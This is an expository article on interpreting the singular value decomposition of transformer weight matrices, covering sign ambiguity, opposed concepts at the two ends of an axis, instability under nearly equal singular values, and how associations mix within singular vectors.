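The eigenvalues are connected to u·v by the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of uvᵀ are u₁v₁, u₂v₂ and so on (the subscripts here number the entries of one vector), and they add up to u·v. For a whole square matrix,

sum of eigenvalues = trace = Σσ(u·v)

For the larger token-by-token matrix, the corresponding sum is Σσ(W_U u)·(W_Eᵀv), where W_E is the input embedding and W_U is the output embedding. It compares the tokens v detects with the tokens u promotes, and is positive when they tend to be the same. This sum is also sign-invariant.

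Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. A small matrix shows why:

```
|  4   −3 |
|  2   −1 |
```

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and both of its singular components have u·v of about 0.51. Yet its last diagonal entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own score by 1. They still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, since these are unlikely to arise by chance, and describe the matrix as copying "on average".

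They used the same test on query-key matrices, where a positive value means that a token attends to tokens like itself. In a two-layer model, they studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. An earlier head first passes each token's identity to the next position. The induction head then matches tokens on the query-key side and copies on the value-output side. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both sides. A later LessWrong post, *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, uses the value-output test to search every head of a small model for one that copies.

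In a suppression head, according to the online notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, the diagonal entries of the token matrix are negative, so attending to a token lowers that token's own score. A head can mix copying and suppression. In the two-by-two example, σ(u·v) is 1.414 for the first component and −0.707 for the second. The trace is their sum, 0.707, so classifying the matrix by trace alone would label it as copying and miss the second component, whose write vector has a negative dot product with its read vector.

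## Opposite ends of one direction

A component writes along +u when v·x is positive and along −u when it is negative, as in the earlier "hot" and "cold" example. Calling one end positive is a convention, but the two opposite responses are a property of W.

One axis can therefore represent two concepts, and a list of top words covers at most one of them. Every component has a second end, since W(−x) = −Wx for any matrix, but whether the model uses that end depends on the inputs the layer receives.

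### Three patterns in the measurements

An analyst can find out by running the model over text and recording v·x for each token. There are three cases:

- The model uses one end. Nearly all the measurements that are far from zero have the same sign, and a word list for the other end describes something the component hardly ever writes.
- The model uses both ends for opposites. The measurements fall on both sides of zero, and the texts at one end have the contrary property to the texts at the other, such as a male or a female subject.
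- The model uses both ends for unrelated things. The measurements again fall on both sides, but the texts at the two ends have nothing to do with each other.

A histogram of v·x is enough to recognise the first case, but it gives only a hint about the other two. Opposites often produce two clumps, because a text usually fits one or the other. Two rare and unrelated concepts produce a large peak at zero with a thin tail on each side. To be certain which case applies, the analyst has to read the texts in both tails.

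Two concepts that share an axis can cancel each other out. Suppose concept A lies along +v and concept B along −v, and a token's vector contains three units of each. The measurement is 3 − 3 = 0, so the component writes nothing, just as if neither concept were present. If the concepts lay on perpendicular axes, both could be measured. The cancellation matters little if A and B rarely occur together, which is true of most opposites but also of many unrelated pairs.

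### Fire and ice

Millidge and Black noticed in 2022 that both ends of a component in GPT-2 medium often had a readable word list. On the first component, one end almost always listed the most frequent tokens and the other the least frequent. On later components, the two ends usually shared a broad subject and covered different aspects of it. One component had hearing at one end and listening at the other. In a head near the end of the model, they found a component with fire at one end and ice at the other.

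They explained the pair by arguing that fire and ice seldom come up together, so placing them at opposite ends of one direction causes little interference. They also suspected that the residual stream contains such opposed pairs, but did not test this. In a forum comment, CRG described similar axes in the embedding matrix of GPT-J, another early open model. One ran from positive to negative sentiment, and another ran from religion to technology, which looks more like a pair of unrelated concepts. All of these examples are based on which words or tokens align with a vector, and none includes measurements of v·x on real text.

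Millidge and Black ran one experiment on the fire-and-ice head. They took a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", deleted one component at a time, and recorded the log-probability of "fire". It fell substantially when they deleted the "fire" vector. It rose when they deleted the "ice" vector, and they took this rise as a sign of the opposed structure.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. Deleting a component subtracts σuvᵀ, which removes both of its ends. If fire and ice had been the two ends of one component, there would have been only one possible deletion, with one result. The two deletions had opposite effects, so they must have removed different components.

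The rise also has a simpler possible explanation. Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering a competitor's score raises the probability of "fire". Suppose the scores for "fire", "ice" and "log" are 2, 1 and 0, which gives "fire" a probability of 0.67. Deleting a component that had added 1 to "ice" and nothing to "fire" raises that probability to 0.79. The raw score of "fire" would have been more informative. If "fire" lay at the opposite end of the "ice" component, and the component was writing its "ice" end on this prompt, then deleting it should raise that score too.

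### Pronouns in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues have since taken measurements on real prompts, though for a small model and a narrow task. They gave GPT-2 small about 300 prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he" or "she". For some value-output components, they averaged the measurement separately over the "he" prompts and the "she" prompts. The table shows the largest component of each of three heads (layers and heads are numbered from zero).

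| Head | Top words of the writing direction | Mean, "he" prompts | Mean, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7 | herself, Her, her | +0.755 | +0.774 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, She | −0.273 | +0.652 |
| Layer 9, head 7 | their, Their, they | −0.334 | −0.174 |

The standard deviations are between 0.018 and 0.041, so prompts of the same kind gave almost the same value.

The two ends of the component in layer 10 represent opposites. With a singular value of 9.15, the component adds about 6.0 units of the "her, she" direction on "she" prompts and subtracts about 2.5 on "he" prompts.

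In layer 9, the component uses only its negative end. On these prompts it lowers "their" and "they", by about 3.1 units when the subject is male and 1.6 when the subject is female, although its word list alone would suggest that it promotes them. Flipping the decomposition's signs would change the word list and make the measurements positive, but the component would still lower "they" on these prompts. The difference between 3.1 and 1.6 also shows that a component can carry information about gender without changing sign.

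The component in layer 11 uses only its positive end. It has a large singular value, 22.07, and adds about 17 units of a feminine direction whoever the prompt is about. The method that Ahmad and colleagues use to find important components gave it a weight of almost zero because it doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The component is still active, but the altered prompt that the method uses as a replacement gives nearly the same measurement, so what the component writes is close to constant.

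These prompts all follow a similar pattern, so a component that uses one end here may well use the other on different text.

### Names and action words in head 9.6

Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 6) helps the model complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". Ahmad and colleagues report that names and other entities average +3.52 on direction 7 of this head, while action words such as "went" and "gave" average −4.44. They describe the direction as a semantic filter that separates who is involved from what is being done, with the action words "suppressed".

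The word "suppressed" would fail the flip test if the figures were values of v·x. Reversing both vectors would then give the names −3.52 and the action words +4.44, so the names would be the suppressed ones.

But the figures come from the query-key matrix, and each is the component's whole contribution to an attention score, σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ), which stays the same when u and v both change sign. The claim that the component lowers the scores of action words therefore holds for these prompts.

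Whether direction 7 raises or lowers a token's score also depends on the token doing the attending. In the example that Ahmad and colleagues plot, that is the last token in the prompt. If the attending token had a u·xᵢ of the opposite sign, the same component would raise the scores of action words and lower those of names. So it is roughly right to say that direction 7 makes the last token attend less to action words than to names, but too broad to say that it suppresses action words.

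The comparison with names matters because attention weights after the softmax depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of −4.44 has no effect by itself. The two groups differ by about 8. A head in GPT-2 small divides its scores by 8 (the square root of its 64 internal dimensions) before the softmax, which leaves a difference of about 1. On its own, direction 7 therefore gives a typical name about 2.7 times the attention of a typical action word, a clear preference but a milder one than "filter" suggests. Ahmad and colleagues report another result directly as a difference. In head 9.9, one component scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower on average than the first.

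### Describing a vector as a sum of concepts

Gentile and colleagues label a vector more carefully than by listing its nearest words, and their method makes the choice of end matter more. CLIP, the model they study, places images and text in a shared space, so they can compare a singular vector with the text embeddings of more than a million concepts. A vector for "a red apple" might be close to both "red" and "apple", but a list of nearest neighbours could easily show only one of them. They therefore write the vector as a sum of a few concepts, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient.

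The algorithm builds the sum step by step:

1. Score every concept by its dot product with the part of the vector that is still unexplained, plus a bonus for being similar to the concepts already chosen.
2. Add the concept with the highest score to the set.
3. Find the non-negative coefficients with which the set best fits the whole vector.
4. Subtract the fitted sum from the vector, and repeat with what is left until the set has, say, five concepts.

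The bonus keeps the set of concepts coherent, although the fit is closer without it. In one head of CLIP's last layer, the first writing direction has a weight of 0.31 on "pink red", 0.16 on "red telephone", and the rest on three other concepts involving red.

Non-negative coefficients make sense for a label, since "0.3 red minus 0.2 telephone" is hard to interpret, but the resulting label describes only one end of the direction. Let "red" be (1, 0) and "apple" be (0, 1). The vector (0.8, 0.6) is then exactly 0.8 "red" plus 0.6 "apple". The opposite end, (−0.8, −0.6), would need coefficients of −0.8 and −0.6, which the method doesn't allow, and any positive amount of either concept makes the fit worse. If the pool also contains "green" at (−1, 0), the best description of this end is 0.8 "green", which leaves the second coordinate unexplained. The two ends therefore need separate fits, which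 can use different concepts and differ in accuracy.

In CLIP, the two ends are no longer exact negatives of each other when the fit begins. Gentile and colleagues first pass the vector through the model's final normalisation, which adds a learned constant, and later subtract the average image embedding. Neither constant changes sign when the vector does.

The paper fits the vector as the decomposition returns it, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives a rule for choosing which end to describe. The appendix does mention that singular vectors are defined only up to sign, but as the reason for using absolute cosines to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

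This affects how to read the labels in their appendix, which pair what a component reads with what it writes. In a head devoted to colours, the pairs include yellow with blue and orange with purple. The pairing is sound because both vectors come from the same decomposition, so an input along the "yellow" end does make the head write along the "blue" end. But real images may not lie at the "yellow" end. The example images can't settle this, because they were chosen as the most similar to each vector and so come from the labelled end. The least similar images would have shown the opposite end.

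The choice of end could also explain some of the poor fits. Even with 50 concepts, the method cannot fully reconstruct every vector. Gentile and colleagues attribute this to content that has no human-readable meaning, which is plausible, but some of those vectors may instead point away from the concepts on their axis. Fitting both ends and comparing the errors would be an easy way to check.

### Rays or directions

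It is still worth asking, as commenters on Millidge and Black's post did, whether the far end of a component is something the model represents or just a consequence of a line having two ends.

One commenter distinguished directions from rays, which start at zero and run only one way. Many concepts seem to have this form. For example, a text can be more or less clearly in Arabic, but it can't contain a negative amount of Arabic. Networks also have a natural source of rays, since a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero outputs only zero or positive values. The commenter argued that if a model stores its concepts as rays, the SVD finds the wrong kind of structure. The decomposition would look the same whether an axis held one ray with nothing at the other end or two unrelated rays.

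The commenter's second point was that rays don't have to be perpendicular, so a residual stream with 768 dimensions could hold 10,000 of them, while the SVD returns at most 768 axes.

Another commenter suspected, from past projects, that the distinction between positive and negative ends was misleading, and suggested non-negative matrix factorisation instead. This method writes a matrix as a product of two matrices without negative entries, so its parts cannot cancel. It doesn't transfer easily to a weight matrix, which has entries of both signs. A more basic problem is that whether an entry is negative depends on the coordinates, and the residual stream has no privileged coordinates. The method of Gentile and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires the amounts of each concept, rather than the entries of the vector, to be non-negative.

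The respondent who defended the SVD accepted that it cannot recover thousands of tightly packed directions, and guessed that it finds something like the average of several similar ones. The respondent also accepted that the network might work with directions between the singular vectors. The main defence was that the post's SVD was of weights, not activations. Singular vectors show where a matrix stretches the stream most, and a single matrix need not pack in as many concepts as the stream does. The respondent's only comment on rays was to ask how they differed from directions.

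The defence is right about the matrix itself. Multiplication by W treats x and −x symmetrically, so no ray can be found in W alone. Rays can exist only in the inputs W receives and in what later nonlinear steps do with its output. A coherent word list at the far end therefore cannot show that the model uses that end, because the list is computed from weights. Opposite ends can even arise because singular vectors have to be perpendicular. The pronoun prompts are better evidence, and they show both kinds of component. But they don't show how common each kind is, because those components were picked for their connection with pronouns.

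More recently, Franco and colleagues concluded that the alignment of singular vectors with features can be a sound basis for identifying features in language models. However, finding that a concept aligns with a singular vector v does not show whether there is a second concept at −v, because a feature that uses only one end of the axis aligns with it as well as one that uses both.

### When both ends act alike

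In a bilinear layer, the two ends of an axis have the same effect, rather than opposite effects as in the cases so far. This layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function f, so its output is W_out(W_gate·x ⊙ W_in·x). Each neuron multiplies two measurements of the input, g·x and w·x, so replacing x with −x changes the sign of both and leaves the product unchanged.

To see what this does to a direction, pick one output of the layer, such as its effect on the score of a single word. That output is a weighted sum of such products, and we can write it as xᵀBx with a symmetric matrix B. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q of length 1, with eigenvalues λ, which gives

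output = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

The term λ(q·x)² squares the measurement, so the sign of q·x has no effect. With λ = 0.5, inputs with q·x = 3 and q·x = −3 both contribute 4.5. If q had fire at one end and ice at the other, this term would respond to both equally. It would detect extreme temperatures, and labeling it "fire" after its top words would miss half of what it responds to.

A single neuron shows where the squares come from. If g and w are perpendicular and have length 1, then

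(g·x)(w·x) = ½(q₁·x)² − ½(q₂·x)², with q₁ = (g + w)/√2 and q₂ = (g − w)/√2

The neuron's output rises when x lies far along q₁ in either direction, and falls when it lies far along q₂. For g·x = 3 and w·x = 1, the squares are 8 and 2, and half their difference is 3, which equals the product of g·x and w·x.

The sign of λ is meaningful, unlike the sign of q. As with aaᵀ and −aaᵀ, we can read it from u·v in the SVD of B, as long as no two eigenvalues have the same absolute value. The product u·v is 1 for a term that raises the output and −1 for a term that lowers it.

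Biases can make the ends differ again. If a bilinear layer adds a constant to each measurement before multiplying, a term can take a form such as λ(q·x + 1)². With λ = 0.5, inputs with q·x = 3 and q·x = −3 contribute 8 and 2. An analyst should check that the layer's biases are zero, or small compared with typical measurements, before treating the two ends as equivalent.

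## Equal and nearly equal singular values

When a component's singular value differs from all the others, the matrix determines its axis but not which end is positive. If two components share a singular value, the matrix doesn't determine their individual axes either. Flipping a sign only swaps the word lists at the two ends of an axis, but choosing different axes can change the lists completely.

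### Rotating a pair

Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. Take any angle θ, write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, and turn both pairs of vectors by that angle:

u₁′ = cu₁ + su₂ and u₂′ = −su₁ + cu₂

v₁′ = cv₁ + sv₂ and v₂′ = −sv₁ + cv₂

When we multiply out the new components, the cross terms cancel:

u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ = (c² + s²)u₁v₁ᵀ + (cs − cs)(u₁v₂ᵀ + u₂v₁ᵀ) + (s² + c²)u₂v₂ᵀ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

The new vectors also have length 1 and are perpendicular, so this is another valid decomposition of the same matrix. W determines the plane that v₁ and v₂ span, the plane that u₁ and u₂ span, and which u belongs to each v (since Wv = σu), but not any axes within the planes.

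The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) has two singular values of 1. Here are two of its decompositions.

| Quantity | One decomposition | After turning by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and u₁ | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) |
| v₂ and u₂ | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (−0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, −0.707) |
| u₁·v₁ and u₂·v₂ | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Measurements of x = (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.707 and −0.707 |
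| Output for x = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If this were a value-output matrix, an analyst using the first decomposition would report one component that copies what it reads and one that writes the opposite, while an analyst using the second would report two components that do neither. Switching decompositions also changes the size of a measurement, which a sign flip does not. Only quantities computed over the pair stay the same, such as the sum of the two u·v values (0 in both cases) and the sum of the squared measurements (1 in both).

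When k singular values are equal, multiplying their left and right singular vectors by the same orthogonal k-by-k matrix leaves the decomposed matrix unchanged. For k = 1, the only such orthogonal matrices are +1 and −1, so the joint sign flip is the one-dimensional case.

Equal values can have a systematic cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, study how word vectors represent a taxonomy in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. They assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in the taxonomy. From this they derive one direction that separates plants from animals, followed by two directions with exactly equal eigenvalues, one of which can separate birds from fish and the other flowers from trees. The eigenvalues are equal because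 the plant and animal branches have the same shape, so swapping them leaves the idealised statistics unchanged.

Rotating these two directions by 45° gives a direction with birds and flowers at one end and fish and trees at the other. Its word list would look like a strange mixture of concepts, although other axes in the same plane separate them cleanly. These directions are eigenvectors of the table of dot products between word vectors, and also left singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are the word vectors. Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in the output embedding of Gemma 2B. In real data, noise makes the equal values slightly different and mixes the directions.

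### How far a small change can turn a vector

Two singular values of a trained matrix are almost never exactly equal, so each has a definite axis for the SVD routine to return. The routine may return the same axis on every run even if that axis isn't meaningful. A better test is to change W slightly and check whether the axis stays about the same.

If σ₁ and σ₂ differ, the cross terms above no longer cancel. Turning both pairs by θ then changes W by a matrix whose largest singular value is (σ₁ − σ₂)sin θ. For a gap of 0.01 and an angle of 30°, this is only 0.005, so a change to W of that size can turn the singular vectors by 30°.

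Two theorems limit how far the vectors can turn. Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved one for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Per-Åke Wedin proved the other for matrices of any shape in 1972. The versions here follow the monograph *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020). Let E be the change to the matrix, and let ‖E‖ be the largest singular value of E.

**Davis–Kahan.** Take a group of eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix M that lie in some interval, and suppose that all eigenvalues of M + E outside the corresponding group are at least Δ away from that interval. Let θ be the largest angle between the subspace spanned by the group's eigenvectors before the change and the one after it. Then

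sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / Δ

**Wedin.** Suppose ‖E‖ is smaller than σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁. Let θ be the largest angle by which the change turns the subspace of the top r left singular vectors or that of the top r right ones. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

The error in the direction is at most about the size of the change divided by the gap. When r = 1, the subspace is a single axis, and the theorem applies to the first singular vector.

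The Δ in the first theorem compares eigenvalues from before the change with others from after it, which is awkward if only one of the matrices is known. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the original eigenvalues. For a single eigenvector, sin θ is at most 2‖E‖ divided by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. They also cover a single singular vector anywhere in the list:

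sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σᵢ₋₁² − σᵢ², σᵢ² − σᵢ₊₁²)

Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and d shows the effect of the gap. Here ‖E‖ = 0.01, and the exact angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 0.02/(1 − d).

| d | Gap | Actual turn | Davis–Kahan limit | Limit from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1° | 1.1° | 2.3° |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 11.5° |
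| 0.99 | 0.01 | 31.7° | 38.2° | none |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 43.6° | 72.0° | none |

"None" means that the formula gives a bound above 1, which every sine satisfies. Wedin's theorem also doesn't apply to the last two rows, because ‖E‖ is not smaller than the gap.

The singular values hardly change. For d = 0.99, they change from 1 and 0.99 to about 1.006 and 0.984. In general, no singular value can change by more than ‖E‖. Two matrices can therefore have almost identical singular values but very different singular vectors.

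Even a tiny change can turn the leading eigenvector of some matrices by a large angle. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives the example of a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Changing each entry of the matrix by ε can give the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). This turns the leading eigenvector by 45°, however small ε is.

These limits describe the worst case, and random noise usually changes the singular vectors less. Suppose E is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers of typical size s. Its largest singular value is about 128s, but the mixing of two particular components depends on u₁ᵀEv₂, which is typically only about s. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives sharper bounds for random noise and points out that Wedin's bound can become loose or vacuous when the gap is small compared with the noise. A vector may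 therefore be stable even when Wedin's bound is uninformative.

### Were the values in GPT-2 far enough apart?

A commenter raised this problem under Millidge and Black's 2022 post. The post plotted the singular values of a value-output matrix, and nearly all seemed to be about 10 or about 0. The commenter argued that the singular vectors with values near 10 were probably largely mixed together, and that only the space they span was well defined.

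A co-author of the post agreed with the algebra but said that the plot was misleading. The matrix has rank 64, and the drop to almost zero after the 64th value took up most of the logarithmic scale. When replotted without the near-zero values, the singular values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6. The co-author thought they were reasonably spaced and that none was close enough to its neighbours to be a likely cause of instability.

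This answers the claim that the values were nearly all equal, but it is more convincing for the first components than for the last ones. The theorems use the linear gap between values, which shrinks down the list when the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If 64 values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4.4% smaller than the one before, and the gap is about 0.44 at the top and 0.027 at the bottom. A change that couples two neighbouring components by 0.01, as in the table, would rotate the top pair by 1.3° and the bottom pair by 18°.

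Neither side compared the gaps between singular values with the size of a relevant change, which would settle the question for a given matrix. A relevant change is one that should not alter what a component means, such as rounding the weights to a lower precision or training for a few more steps. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies Wedin's theorem in this way to the weights before and after one training step. An analyst can also skip the theorem, decompose the matrices before and after the change, and measure the angle between each old vector and its counterpart. If the angles are small for every such change, the vectors are stable enough to interpret individually.

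### Which parts of the spectrum look random

Random matrices offer a baseline for what the gaps should look like in a part of the spectrum where training has left little trace. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared this baseline with trained image classifiers, including the older networks AlexNet and VGG19. They rescaled the singular values so that the average gap was 1, and found that the gaps followed the distribution known for random matrices:

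P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, only about 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5% for values scattered independently. But in a large matrix the average gap is itself tiny. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values between zero and the largest, so the average gap is about 1/4,096 of the largest value, and singular values are normally nearly equal to their neighbours.

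Thamm and colleagues also tested the singular vectors. They could not distinguish the entries of most vectors from random numbers, and the exceptions belonged mainly to the largest singular values. They caution that vectors that look random may still contain learned information, because a network that had learned to copy another network with random weights would look random too.

Transformers are less simple. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the range expected for a random matrix of the same shape. Query matrices had many values above this range, while the values of attention-output matrices mostly stayed inside it. Some MLP matrices had values both above and below it. Staats and colleagues then compared each reading direction with the main directions in which the layer's inputs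 vary. In one BERT matrix, the cosine of the best match was above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values, and much lower in between. Chance would give about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions, so the alignment is real, but it is partial, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°.

They also removed a tenth of Pythia's singular values at a time and measured how much worse it predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle tenths. Removing BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions barely reduced its accuracy, while removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. According to the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential.

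Their explanation is that all the singular values of a non-square matrix start well above zero, so training can lower one of them to give a direction less weight relative to the others. A small value can therefore be something the model learned.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, studied the attention matrices of 11 transformers. They estimated an upper limit for the random part of each matrix and set every singular value above it (an "outlier") to zero. In Mistral 7B, this lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In LLaMA 2 7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, which means many of them must lie close to their neighbours.

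Removing singular values below the limit did less damage, but when Dewage and colleagues removed as many of them from LLaMA 2 7B as there were outliers, MMLU accuracy still fell by 12.9 percentage points. The drop was extreme for the value matrices of LLaMA 3 8B, where removing only 7,013 singular values from the supposedly random part lowered the score from 66.0% to 25.4%.

The removal experiments show that a part of the spectrum matters, but they don't show that its individual vectors do. If some singular values within a tenth of the spectrum are equal, an analyst can choose different singular vectors for them, but removing the whole tenth subtracts the same matrix regardless of the choice. The first few components are usually the best candidates for individual names because there are large gaps between their singular values. The small singular values carry information too, but an analyst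 needs to check the gaps between them before assigning that information to particular vectors.

### Naming a subspace

Even when individual singular vectors are unstable, the subspace they span may be stable. Adding 0.01 to every off-diagonal entry of a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.99 and 0.2 turns the first singular vector by about 32°. The plane spanned by the first two turns by only about 1°, because its stability depends on the gap between 0.99 and 0.2. A sound description of this matrix would therefore identify the plane without singling out axes within it.

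*Principal angles* measure how much two subspaces differ, regardless of the axes chosen in either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses them to compare the top k right singular vectors of two weight differences. If the columns of V_A and V_B are these two sets of vectors, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the k principal angles. An angle near 0° means that the subspaces nearly share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that each subspace has a direction nearly perpendicular to the whole of the other. If k = 2 and the columns of V_B are those of V_A rotated by 45° within their plane, both principal angles are zero.

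In code, with `E` as the change to be tested:

```
Vh  = torch.linalg.svd(W)[2]
Vh2 = torch.linalg.svd(W + E)[2]
single = (Vh * Vh2).sum(dim=1).abs()
group  = torch.linalg.svdvals(Vh[:k] @ Vh2[:k].T).clamp(max=1)
```

The variable `single` holds one cosine per vector, and `group` holds the cosines of the principal angles for the top k. If the values in `group` are high but those in `single` are low, only the subspace is stable. Two vectors that swap places in the list also produce low values in `single`, which complicates matching vectors across an edit. The last step of the code handles cosines that rounding has pushed slightly above 1, which have no corresponding angle. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) recommends the same precaution.

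That paper reports the mean of the principal angles, which can hide a large difference in one direction. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and differ completely in the tenth, the mean is only 9°, while the largest angle is 90°. Reporting the largest angle as well is safer, especially if the missing direction could be the one of interest.

Nava and Wyart compared subspaces for this reason. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles and compared it with a baseline in which the word labels were shuffled. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses the same average to test stability when selecting a subspace for steering a model towards a particular language. It recomputes the subspace on resampled data and takes the median overlap between pairs of results. It also requires a sufficiently large ratio between neighbouring singular values at the cutoff.

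*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the top k singular vectors of a weight difference recover the subspaces of an unwanted "persona" that the model learned in training. The sine of the largest angle of error is at most ε/(1 − ε), where ε measures the disturbance from the intended task and from sampling relative to the persona's weakest component. For ε = 0.1, the error is at most about 6.4°. The theorem doesn't identify the individual singular vectors within these subspaces, which would also require gaps between their singular values.

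An analyst who wants single axes within a stable subspace has to get them from something other than W, such as the layer's inputs. Kanavati and colleagues choose the rotation that makes the measurements along the axes as statistically independent as possible. They illustrate this with a cloud of data points that spreads equally in two directions. The sides of a square cloud determine two axes, up to sign and order, but if the cloud is round, as with Gaussian data, no rotation is better than any other. Axes chosen this way depend on the model's input text, so different text may give different axes for the same W.

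## Why a singular vector can mix several concepts

A singular vector can have a settled sign and a large gap and still not correspond to any single concept. W determines the vector, but only as a direction of strong stretch, and treating that direction as a concept takes further assumptions. Ahmad and colleagues make them when they write that singular vectors "isolate independent computational units" within a head or an MLP. For that to be true of W, three conditions have to hold:

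- The concepts that W reads are perpendicular to each other, and so are the concepts that it writes.
- There are no more of these concepts than the rank of W.
- The directions that W stretches most are the ones that matter most to the model.

Suppose W is a sum of terms s·eaᵀ, one per concept, where e and a have length 1, the vectors on each side are perpendicular and the strengths s all differ. This sum is already an SVD of W. Since the SVD of such a matrix is unique up to sign, an SVD routine must return the concepts. Perpendicular vectors cannot outnumber the rank, so the second condition follows from the first, but it can also fail for a separate reason. The third condition justifies starting at the top of the list.

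### Two associations in one matrix

Let W store two associations, so that reading a makes it write e₁ and reading b makes it write e₂:

W = e₁aᵀ + e₂bᵀ

For example, a could stand for France and e₁ for Paris, b for Italy and e₂ for Rome. All four vectors have length 1, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular. The two countries have something in common, so let a·b = 0.5, which makes the angle between a and b 60°.

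The left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ. In the coordinates e₁ and e₂, this matrix contains the dot products of the reading directions, so its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and their square roots are the singular values. Computing each v as Wᵀu/σ gives

σ₁ ≈ 1.22, u₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, v₁ = (a + b)/√3

σ₂ ≈ 0.71, u₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, v₂ = a − b

Each component mixes the two stored associations. The first reads both countries equally and writes both capitals. The second gives France and Paris one sign and Italy and Rome the other, although the two pairs aren't opposites in the model.

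The checks from earlier sections don't detect this. The gap is 0.52, so both vectors are stable. The value of v₂·x is 0.5 for France and −0.5 for Italy, as it would be for a real pair of opposites. An axis with fire at one end and ice at the other could arise in the same way.

Reducing the overlap doesn't help if the strengths are equal. What matters is the overlap relative to the difference in strength. For W = s₁e₁aᵀ + s₂e₂bᵀ, the writing directions turn away from e₁ and e₂ by an angle θ, where

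tan 2θ = 2s₁s₂(a·b) / (s₁² − s₂²)

| Strengths | a·b | Singular values | u₁ from e₁ | v₁ from a | v₂ from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.22, 0.71 | 45° | 30° | 60° |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 1.005, 0.995 | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 3.05, 0.85 | 10° | 3° | 33° |
| 3 and 1 | 0.1 | 3.00, 0.99 | 2° | 1° | 6° |

With strengths of 3 and 1, the mixing in the writing directions falls to about 10°, and v₁ is almost exactly a. But v₂ has to be perpendicular to v₁, and b is only 60° from a, so v₂ ends up 33° from b. The stronger association can therefore come out nearly unmixed while the weaker one is distorted.

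### Are the concepts perpendicular?

The strongest evidence for the first condition comes from Franco and colleagues, who built a toy model in which they could see the concepts directly. Each token was a sum of feature vectors, and an attention head had to respond when one particular feature was in the attending token and another was in the attended token. In one run, the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to recognise 20 pairs of them. After training, all 20 pairs lined up with the singular vectors of the query-key matrix.

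This was possible because training penalised interference between features, which made the features the head used perpendicular to each other and to the rest. Training could do the same in a real model for the concepts a head uses, even if it cannot for every concept in the residual stream.

The setup was favourable, though. The 20 pairs had target scores from 26 down to 7, with no two equal in strength. The toy model also had only one head, whereas many heads read a real residual stream, and each may need different features to be perpendicular.

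Franco and colleagues also worked out that, when the features stay fixed, a head trained to respond to a single pair of features, x and y, ends up with one component. Its query-side vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x, where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the attending token. The key-side vector has the same form. The inverse corrects for overlaps between features, and the query-side vector is parallel to x if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

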